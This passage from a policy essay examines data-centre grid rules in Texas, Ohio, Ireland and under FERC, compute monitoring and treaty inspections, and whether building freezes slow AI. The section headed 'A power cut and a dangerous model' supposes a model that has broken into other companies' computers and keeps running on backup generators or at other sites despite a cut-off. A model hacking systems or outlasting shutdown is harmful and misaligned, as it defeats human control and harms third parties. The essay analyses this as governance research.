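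Data centres that are never built can also raise bills, because PJM buys capacity years ahead based on forecasts. This is why the manufacturers care so much about AEP Ohio's numbers.

Ohio has closed one smaller gap. Customers there can choose an electricity supplier or use a default service, for which the utility buys power in bulk. A large data centre suddenly switching to the default service could push up the price for households. *PUCO sets process to protect AEP Ohio customers* (Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, 2026) describes an order under which a data centre must give 180 days' notice before it switches, and AEP Ohio will buy its power separately and charge it the full cost.

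### Cutting the supply in Texas

Texas passed the best-known cut-off law in 2025. Reporters called it a "kill switch", as Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* noted, but Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* is narrower than the nickname suggests. It gives ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid, three ways to reduce demand when power is short:

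1. ERCOT can pay volunteers of 75 megawatts or more to use less, with at least 24 hours' notice.
2. Once it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have large customers with backup generators ordered either to run them or to cut their use.
3. If supply still falls short and utilities have to disconnect customers, they can disconnect data centres too. Large customers that connected to high-voltage lines after 2025 must have equipment for this, with exceptions for critical industrial and natural gas sites.

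The second measure often won't stop any computing, because a data centre can comply with the order by switching to its own generators and keep running its models.

The law also covers data centres that connect directly at an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, refuse it or set conditions. If the commission does not act within those 60 days, the arrangement goes ahead.

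An early test concerned a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm in Texas. It was the second planned for the site, and the two together would use about 525 megawatts, twice what the wind farm can produce. The developer, Crusoe, argued that the first data centre's duty to cut its use was enough. The commission disagreed, and Utility Dive reports that the commission's July 2026 order also requires the second data centre to be able to cut its whole load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, without payment and, if necessary, by physically opening the breaker. Chris Talley, who runs GridTracker, thought such projects would now need enough backup power to keep running without the grid, though he called this an untested assumption.

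New Jersey's law also requires data centres to be cut off before homes, except for loads that officials designate as critical. A data centre that has paid for enough capacity gets some protection from being cut off early, so the richest operators may be the least likely to lose power.

### When the queue is longer than the grid

SB 6 was also meant to clear out speculative requests. It requires developers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, prove they control a site, make a financial commitment, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. But the legislature left the details to the utility commission, which didn't publish a draft until March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

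By August, Texas had requests to connect 474 gigawatts to its grid, about 90% of them from data centres (Foley & Lardner, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). That is nearly eight times the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025, so most of these projects cannot be real. When the state surveyed 377 companies about their plans, only 28 replied.

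On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres, and no project could move forward until it was complete, according to the Texas Governor's Office's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reported that ERCOT hoped to finish by that month. Abbott had also paused environmental permits for data centres, which regulators began reviewing again in November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). A Republican governor in a state eager for new industry had imposed something close to a moratorium because of the grid.

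Ireland reached this point earlier. Data centres used 5% of its metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. Most of them are near Dublin. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to judge each new application by whether the area was short of capacity, whether the data centre could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its use on request. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission system, then made clear that new data centres in the Dublin area should not expect a connection before 2028. People called this a moratorium, although no law banned construction.

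Some developers planned to get round it by burning gas on site with no grid connection. In 2022 the government said that such projects went against national policy, partly because of their emissions.

The regulator replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generation or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand, and make them available to the electricity market. After a six-year transition, it must also cover 80% of its annual use with new renewable power from Ireland. In a shortage, the grid operator can now call on generators that some developers would otherwise have built to avoid connecting to the grid.

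### Federal rules for connection

In the United States, the federal government has mostly tried to speed up connections. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for large loads that connect to the interstate transmission network. FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (April 2026) listed the steps FERC had already taken, including its December 2025 order to the grid operator PJM on data centres at power plants.

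That order dealt with the loss of power to everyone else if a data centre takes the output of a nuclear plant that already supplies the region. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that an existing plant cannot withdraw its capacity from the grid until the upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable are in service, and that the plant's owner must pay for them.

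On 18 June 2026 the commission acted on Wright's request. It ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to revise its terms for large loads or justify the existing ones, rather than writing a single national rule. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) says such orders have produced workable terms in the past with less risk of lawsuits. Hissom, a utility consultant, expects data centres of 20 megawatts or more to face shorter queues and pay a larger share of upgrade costs. ERCOT is largely outside the commission's authority, so Texas will keep its own system.

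If the orders work, they will weaken whatever braking effect the queue now has.

### Leaving the grid

A developer facing a six-year wait can build its own power plant instead. On-site power usually costs more, but Depp points out that a company racing to install chips may lose more by waiting. Prime Data Centers, for example, has proposed a 450-megawatt site beside a gas plant in Pennsylvania and says it can operate "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility connection. Depp warns that such a site may still depend on the grid for backup power and balancing.

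A data centre that generates only part of its own power can also reduce its minimum payment to the utility. AEP Ohio lets a customer subtract its own generation from the capacity it contracts for if it has equipment that instantly cuts its load when a generator fails. A 300-megawatt data centre would normally pay for at least 255 megawatts. With 200 megawatts of turbines on site, it could contract for 100 megawatts and pay for at least 82.5.

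States can try to extend their rules to developers who generate their own power behind the meter, and New Jersey's law requires a fair charge for any use of the grid, including backup. But a site with no grid connection isn't a customer, so it has no contract for officials to put terms in and no breaker for the utility to open. It would still need an air permit if it burned gas.

The GRID Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would push more data centres in this direction. It would require new large data centres to get their power from sources separate from the grid and give existing ones ten years to switch. This would protect household bills much better than a minimum payment, because data centres would no longer compete with homes for the same power plants. But nearly all the electricity rules described above could no longer be used to influence the AI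 industry. Like the moratorium bill, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

A state that acts alone may lose data centres to its neighbours. WHYY's *N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay* reported that Brian Lipman, New Jersey's advocate for utility customers, supported the idea of making data centres bring new generation but warned that if only New Jersey required it, "they'll just go across the river to Pennsylvania". Pennsylvania is also in PJM, so New Jersey's customers would face the same higher prices without the jobs or taxes. The final law encourages new generation but doesn't require it.

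### A power cut and a dangerous model

Electricity rules give scarce power to whoever can pay, post collateral and wait. That probably favours the largest AI companies, not all of which are careful. A small safety research laboratory would find AEP Ohio's terms harder to meet than a reckless company with a good credit rating would.

The Texas cut-off applies only in grid emergencies and might not stop a dangerous model, although it looks more useful for safety than the other electricity rules because it can stop a data centre within minutes. Suppose that on a mild night in April, engineers at a large site in Texas find that a model has broken into other companies' computers. The grid has plenty of power, so SB 6 gives nobody the authority to disconnect the site. During a shortage on an August evening, the utility could disconnect it, but the site's generators might start and keep the model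 running. The model could also be running in another state. If it were still in training, its developer would lose little work, because companies save their progress regularly and could resume when the power returned.

The same breaker can be opened for any reason, so Texas has already required some of the equipment that an AI shutdown law would need. A legislature would still have to define a dangerous model, decide which official can order a shutdown, and make the order cover backup generators and every other site where the model runs.

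## Monitoring compute at the facility

An official with the power to disconnect a dangerous model would still need to know where it was running. Compute monitoring could supply that knowledge without stopping anyone from building. The main measures, from the least revealing to the most, are:

| Measure | What officials learn | What they still can't tell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Where the sites are and who runs them | Whether a site does AI work | Germany's national register |
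| Energy and water reports | How much each site consumes | Which customers and models use the power | The EU's reporting duty |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents the chips | What the customer runs on them | An American proposal of 2024 |
| Reports of large training runs | What a developer says it is training | Whether the developer left anything out | The American order of 2023 |
| On-site inspection | What the chips are doing | Whether there are more chips elsewhere | A draft treaty of 2025 |

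### Registers and energy reports

Germany's national register should let the public look up the electricity and water use of individual data centres for the first time. In *Ein Armutszeugnis für die Bundesregierung* (Dachwitz, 2026), Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, said the data were grossly incomplete and that pressure from large technology companies would make the register less open again. Journalists have tried to fill such gaps elsewhere, and *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) gives energy, water and emissions estimates for thousands of European projects.

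The EU has collected much of this information since 2024. Operators of data centres above the 500-kilowatt threshold report to a national authority, which passes the figures to the European Commission (Green Web Foundation). About 770 sites reported in the first round, 36% of those that should have (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*). Many operators lacked complete or accurate data (Techzine, *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*).

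Worries about confidentiality then damaged the second round, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The Netherlands published its figures earlier and more openly than any other member state, which let outsiders see how poor some of the data were.

The European Commission publishes combined figures for data centres on an online dashboard, but EU rules keep each site's energy and water use secret. In September 2026 the journalism group Lighthouse Reports challenged this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). The group's main complaint is that officials already have the figures and won't release them (Lighthouse Reports, 2026, *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance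 Committee*).

Starting in August 2027, a new EU scheme will give each data centre a public label with a grade from A to G, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Sites that support defence are exempt. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) objects to a clause that would keep each site's environmental impact confidential.

The grades depend on two ratios, one for electricity and one for water. The electricity ratio is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use, and 1.15 or less earns an A. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, warn that such ratios can hide growing consumption. Suppose a site draws 13 megawatts, of which its computers use 10, giving a ratio of 1.3. The owner triples the computers' use to 30 megawatts and improves the cooling, so the whole site draws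 34.5. The ratio falls to 1.15 and the site earns an A, although it uses 2.7 times as much electricity. Anyone trying to track AI needs the total, which the ratio doesn't show.

The U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, Sanders's moratorium, would make far more information public. Its quarterly reports would cover each AI data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, financing, and agreements over land and utilities. The list omits chips, customers and models, but it is a minimum, so the Energy Department could add a chip count.

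The department could check the reports through subpoenas and inspections. Inspectors would sometimes have to ask what the chips were doing before they could tell whether a site did AI work "at scale" and was therefore covered by the bill.

### How small a site can be and still matter

Satellite images and electricity records show how big a site is, but not which model it is running or whether it is training a model or answering users.

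The smaller a site is, the harder it is to see its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column of this table assumes that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed and uses Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite can see | Time to repeat GPT-4's training |
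|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for a building that size | 2 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 20 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 17 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres above about 10 megawatts are reliably visible in satellite images. The evidence for that limit is thin, because it comes from one computer program that detected every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

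Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power at that scale. In these records, a 100-kilowatt site looks like any of millions of ordinary business customers.

The 10-megawatt limit may be adequate today but not for long, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount falls by two thirds each year, then within two years a site with 1,000 chips could train a model that matches GPT-4 in about ten weeks instead of 20 months. From above, the site would look like a hospital's cooling plant. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that developers may be able to spread a large training run over many small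 sites, though less efficiently.

Sales records can help investigators find data centres that don't show up in satellite images. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

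### Who rents the chips, and what they train

Cloud providers could verify the identity of anyone who rents a large number of chips, as banks must do with their customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes such checks together with physical audits of data centres. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks only for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

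Officials would learn from a customer check who was behind a site like Saline, but not what the tenant was training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer can also divide its work among several providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each. Somebody would have to combine the records to catch this. The checks also miss companies, such as Google, that train on their own chips and have no outside landlord to question them.

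President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if it used mainly biological sequence data. They also had to disclose their cybersecurity measures and how they managed risks. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report their location and capacity, which was the closest the United States has come to a register of AI sites. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

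The main threshold was probably too high. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Rahman, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule written in 2023 to cover the next generation of models would have missed one released almost two years later. The EU's AI Act now requires safety evaluations for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 keeps the higher 2023 threshold. Both laws regulate models rather than data centres, and rely heavily on what developers say about their own training.

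Officials could test those statements if they also had a register of chips. Suppose a developer declares a single run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, but the register lists it as having 48,000 chips, as in the earlier 100-megawatt example. Those chips could have performed eight times as many operations in that time. The developer might plausibly reply that the other chips were answering users, and officials could not disprove this with an electricity bill.

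### Inspectors inside the building

Settling that question requires access to the chips. The most detailed plan for such access is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². Some existing models had already passed the upper limit, so the treaty would stop frontier training while letting data centres keep running.

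Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a site declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would list the type and number of chips at every site, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

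Inspectors could not simply visit once a month. The 48,000 chips in the earlier example could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five hours, so the treaty calls for continuous checks:

1. The operator declares what its chips have been doing.
2. Inspectors rerun some of that work and compare the results.
3. Power and network sensors help to show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity.
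4. Cameras watch for anyone who adds, removes or alters chips.
5. If doubts remain, the operator has to switch the chips off.

Much of the equipment needed to monitor compute at a facility does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check: security features inside chips, devices that read network traffic, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The last three could start fairly soon. A determined state could probably get round the three technical checks until engineers have made much more progress on them.

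Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements, including a 2025 report on verification by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Seven, including the Oxford report, include on-site inspectors. The Oxford report also includes challenge inspections, which one country can request when it suspects another of cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to become the hardest part as the necessary sites get smaller.

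### The objection that monitoring would outlast its purpose

A government that knows where every large cluster is, who rents it and what it runs could use that knowledge against a newspaper or an opposition party. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including monitoring training runs and tracking researchers.

The monitoring would also tend to spread, because a threshold lowered to keep up with better algorithms would eventually cover home computers. To avoid monitoring those, Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes training more efficient, and enforce the restriction partly by interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits for 30 days without prior approval from the United States and China.

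Mueller, a critic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing. This goes too far as a criticism of rules for the thousand or so largest sites, but it is much stronger against a treaty whose threshold starts at 16 chips and may have to be lowered.

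Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a strong reply for people who expect superintelligence soon. People who think it is far off have less reason to accept inspectors now, and even those who expect it soon should want limits on what the inspectors can do.

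Monitoring can be designed to collect less information. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, with technology that checks a claim without revealing the model or data behind it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. If an operator had tampered with 33 of the 667 racks in a 100-megawatt site, an inspector who opened 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, without reading anyone's data.

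Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each supervised training run, so neither government could quietly excuse its own companies. But an American company would then have a Chinese inspector in its building. The treaty forbids inspectors to take data away, but this may not reassure the company. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

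Baker and colleagues are especially cautious about monitoring tools that can also shut chips down, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a remote off switch, but the Oxford report does not.

An expiry date would force governments to justify the monitoring again. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles allowed inspections for 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001, while the ban on the missiles continued until 2019. The draft AI treaty has no such date and might last for decades. S. 4214 would require quarterly reports even after the moratorium ends, until Congress repealed the requirement.

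A reporting rule is easier to end than a control built into chips. Trump ended the 2023 reporting rule by signing an order. If governments had required off switches in the chips, the switches would have stayed in place until the owners replaced the hardware, typically after a few years.

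## Whether limits on building slow AI or move it

Officials use compute monitoring to find out how many chips exist. A moratorium, or a long wait for a grid connection, is supposed to reduce how many are running. But a limit on building may not slow AI if companies build elsewhere, get more AI work out of their existing data centres, or find methods that need less compute. The chips a limit holds back can also arrive in a rush once the limit ends.

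No country with a large AI industry has banned data centre construction nationwide, so the evidence on relocation comes from two imperfect comparisons. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry said in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) that it had stopped releasing state land for data centres and paused their development on existing state land. The government was worried about the water and electricity they would use. In the five years before the pause, Singapore had approved 14 data centres with 768 megawatts of computing equipment, two and a half times the capacity it approved in the five years before that.

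Capacity inside Singapore kept growing anyway. It was about 1,000 megawatts in 2021, according to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), and 1,400 by May 2024, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*. By then, officials had provisionally awarded only 80 megawatts under their new rules, so most of the increase probably came from projects they had approved before the pause.

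Data centre capacity grew much faster in Johor, the Malaysian state connected to Singapore by a one-kilometre causeway. Johor reportedly had 10 megawatts in operation around 2020, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green*. The research firm DC Byte counted 487 megawatts in mid-2025, in *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025). A year later the total was 1,110 megawatts, with another 602 under construction, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). The credit rating agency Moody's gave a lower figure, about 897 megawatts, in May 2026, as reported in Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*. Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent invested there. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from Singapore's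 pause at $35 billion.

Singapore had been approving about 154 megawatts a year, so three years without approvals held back roughly 460 megawatts. Johor passed that amount around the middle of 2025, three years after the pause ended. If the missing sites had taken about two years to build, they would have opened between 2021 and 2024. The region therefore probably lost some capacity for a while, then gained more than it had lost.

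The pause can't explain all of Johor's growth. Most of the capacity opened after Singapore resumed accepting projects, during a worldwide AI boom. Johor also had cheaper land and power, regardless of the pause. Singapore still rations new sites. It allocated 200 megawatts in August 2026, and Fitch Ratings expects much of the demand it turned away to go to Johor.

Johor is now tightening its own rules. In late 2025 it banned two types of data centre that use very large amounts of water, and new projects have to show where their electricity will come from. An analyst at the property firm Savills told reporters that developers were already asking more about Thailand.

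Singapore's case is a good guide to what happens when a single American state stops building. A developer that New York turns away can go to Pennsylvania with the same investors and chips, much as one that Singapore turned away could go to Johor. AI training is especially easy to move because no user is waiting for an instant reply. A national ban in the United States would push far more construction abroad than Singapore's limits did, since Singapore had only about a gigawatt of data centres. The export clause in S. 4214 is meant to stop the chips from following.

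### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the public record and earns new bitcoins. The total number of guesses per second, called the hashrate, measures the network's computing power.

China's share of mining had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. The government banned mining that June, and the worldwide hashrate fell 38% in a month, as Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift*. The centre's data show where mining took place before and after:

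| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

After the world's largest mining country banned the industry, the network took only about six months to recover. It hit a low of 57 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second on 27 June and was almost back to its earlier level by 21 December, at 194. In February 2022 it set a record of 248, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

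The reported figure of zero for Chinese mining in August is almost certainly wrong. It jumped to 22% of the world total in September, faster than anyone could have built new sites. The Cambridge researchers think many miners never stopped and had used foreign internet addresses to hide where they were. Some of the mining that appeared to move abroad therefore never left China. China was back at 14% of world mining in late 2025, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025).

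Kazakhstan followed a similar path to Johor's, but faster. Cryptocurrency miners arrived, power cuts followed, and within months the government was raising taxes on miners and pursuing those who hadn't registered.

AI would be harder to move than Bitcoin mining was. A mining machine works alone, so its owner can put it in a shed with cheap electricity and an ordinary internet connection. Chips that train a model together are hard to scatter across many sites. Miners also already owned the machines they moved and did not need an American export licence to ship them. AI chips are scarce, and the United States controls where the best ones can go.

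The comparison still supports the critics in one respect. When Chinese miners switched off their machines, other miners' share of the rewards rose, which gave people in Texas and Georgia a reason to buy the idle machines. A limit on AI data centres would similarly raise the price of renting compute, rewarding anyone who could build where the limit didn't apply.

### More AI from the same buildings

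Even if nobody could build new data centres anywhere, the leading developers could still take over machines that now do other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Dedicated AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic used a small fraction of them, and Google's AI laboratory used perhaps slightly under half of Google's chips. During a freeze, a company with enough money could outbid other users, and a company like Google could move chips between departments.

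Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Developers have already made up the difference partly by training for longer and giving each run more of the available chips. They can't do this indefinitely, because at those rates the largest run's share of the world's compute doubles each year, and a share that started at 5% would reach 100% in a little over four years. Spare capacity is also scarce. Only 0.7% of rental data-centre space in Johor was vacant in the first half of 2026.

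Better methods have no such ceiling, at least in the short run. Barnett's range for the yearly gain is very wide, from 3-fold to 60-fold, but several estimates are near the lower end. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 3-fold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds that two other estimates nearly agree, with the compute needed halving every six to eight months. Epoch AI's researchers are less sure. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, they put the yearly gain at several-fold, possibly 10-fold or more, and warn that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistics.

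MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its 60-fold estimate on how quickly developers match an existing model with less compute. The company that builds the most capable model has no existing model to match, so the estimate is more informative about developers who are catching up than about the leader.

A freeze could either slow improvements in efficiency or speed them up. Researchers usually test new methods by training trial models, and they would have less compute for this than they had planned. But scarcity would also give them a stronger reason to look for ways to use less compute. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

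### How far behind a 12-month freeze would leave a developer

If a developer's compute normally doubles every T months, a 12-month freeze leaves it with this fraction of what it would have had:

2^(−12/T)

Epoch AI's estimates give three possible values of T, the doubling time: 9 months for quarterly chip sales, 7 months for the record computing capacity at one site, and 5.2 months for the compute behind frontier training runs. The developer would have 40%, 30% or 20%, respectively, of the compute it had expected.

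The 9-month figure is the best of these for judging a limit on buildings, because it measures sales of new chips, which need buildings to house them. But the calculation here assumes that the total stock of chips grows at the same rate as sales, and the stock may be growing faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubled about every 7 months.

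A developer left with 40% of the compute it expected after a one-year freeze is less than a year behind, because its methods have kept improving. If efficiency triples each year, what the developer can do grows by a factor of 3 during the freeze, instead of the 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 it would have gained with more compute as well. At the normal rate, it would have reached a factor of 3 after six and a half months, so the freeze has put it five and a half months behind.

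The general formula for a 12-month freeze is:

months behind = 12 × H ÷ (T + H)

H is the number of months better methods take to halve the compute needed, about 7.6 if efficiency triples each year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the developer falls only 3.4 months behind, and at MIRI's 60-fold rate, about 2 months.

Real limits would let some growth through. This table keeps the 9-month doubling and adds one loophole at a time:

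| What happens during the 12 months | Compute compared with no freeze | Developer is behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and efficiency both stand still | 40% | 12 months |
| Efficiency triples | 40% | 5.5 months |
| Half of the year's planned capacity also opens | 70% | 2 months |
| The developer also raises its share of all compute by a quarter | 88% | 3 to 4 weeks |

The result is the same whether that half opens in Michigan, because lawmakers exempted projects already under way, or in Malaysia, because the builders moved there.

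The most important assumption may be how a ban treats half-built sites. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. A ban on new projects only would therefore hardly affect openings of the largest data centres for two years, and the shortage would appear in the third. A ban like S. 4214, which stops work in progress, would affect openings at once.

The length of the freeze matters just as much. Under the assumptions in the second row, a complete three-year freeze would delay the developer by more than 16 months. The delay would approach three years only if efficiency also stopped improving. So a delay of years needs a long freeze with few exemptions and nowhere else to build. A one-year pause with the usual exemptions would probably delay a leading company by weeks or a couple of months.

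All of this treats ability as a product of compute and efficiency, which is a simplification. It also assumes that growth resumes at its old speed after the freeze.

### A rush when the freeze ends

That last assumption may be wrong, because companies would still have the money they didn't spend during the freeze. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Suppose a company had planned to spend $10 billion on chips this year and $10 billion next year. If a freeze makes it wait and spend $20 billion next year, all of its chips are newer, and it ends up with about 20% more compute than without the freeze.

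Some people in the AI safety movement who oppose a moratorium consider a sudden jump in compute after a freeze worse than steady growth. When compute grows gradually, each model is somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers can study its faults before the next one arrives. A jump could skip several of those steps. The freeze would also have given developers a year to think of better ways to use the new chips.

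The rush would probably be smaller than the spending sum implies. Chip factories can't make two years' worth of chips in one year, and they probably wouldn't keep producing at full speed for customers with nowhere to install them. Companies would also lack buildings, though they could shorten the wait by buying land and arranging power during the freeze. Construction can be fast when both are ready. One operator in Johor told DC Byte that it had built a data centre from prefabricated parts in eight months, although a gigawatt site is a much larger job.

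The effect of a freeze also depends on how it ends. The Bitcoin network more than quadrupled in the eight months after its low, because no government controlled the miners' return. Singapore had no comparable rush at home. It released 80 megawatts, then planned for at least 300 more, and chose the operators itself. An American moratorium could end as Singapore's did, with a yearly quota instead of a single reopening date, but S. 4214 contains no quota.

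### Whether the chips would have anywhere else to go

A national limit in the United States would affect most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went there. If American sites stopped taking new chips, other countries would have to install chips at about 3.6 times their usual rate to use them all (100 ÷ 28). American projects also move faster than those in most other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), so replacement sites abroad would tend to open later than the American ones would have.

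The Gulf states are the most obvious alternative, since they have cheap energy and ample capital. In a forecast in Asterisk, data centre capacity in the Middle East grows from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 over five years. That is less than the 5 gigawatts Meta now plans for a single project in Louisiana, according to Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard ’round the world*. The region has also become dangerous. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 7 March 2026, and a month later Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate, OpenAI's project in the Emirates, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026).

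Other places that could host data centres have also reached limits. Denmark's grid operator paused large new connections after data centres requested 14 gigawatts, twice the country's peak demand. Ireland and Johor have also tightened their rules.

The best reason to think a limit on building could hold is that TSMC still makes almost all leading chips, so Washington can stop a large share of them from reaching foreign data centres. China could not do the same with cryptocurrency mining machines in 2021. If a building ban came with strict export controls, developers would have few other places to build.

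Without such controls, chip scarcity would push AI development abroad. If TSMC keeps making the same number of chips and American data centres can't take them, somebody abroad will buy them, and the buyer may well be an American company. Microsoft and Amazon already have sites in Johor. In that case, the chips would train the same models for the same owners, but American officials would have less power to inspect them, and local environmental rules might be weaker.

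Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large planned projects outside the United States, Europe and China, though many of them may never be built. An American ban would make investors much keener to finish them. The forecasts for the Gulf and Asia all assume that companies can still build in the United States, so they probably understate what those regions would build under a ban.

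### The argument about China

Opponents of a moratorium in Congress most often say that it would hand the lead to China. The compute figures suggest this would not happen quickly. About 10% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including the chips it makes itself. If the American total stayed the same and China's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China would have about a third as much compute as the United States after one year and would catch up after about 26 months.

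China could hardly keep up that pace with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks advanced memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

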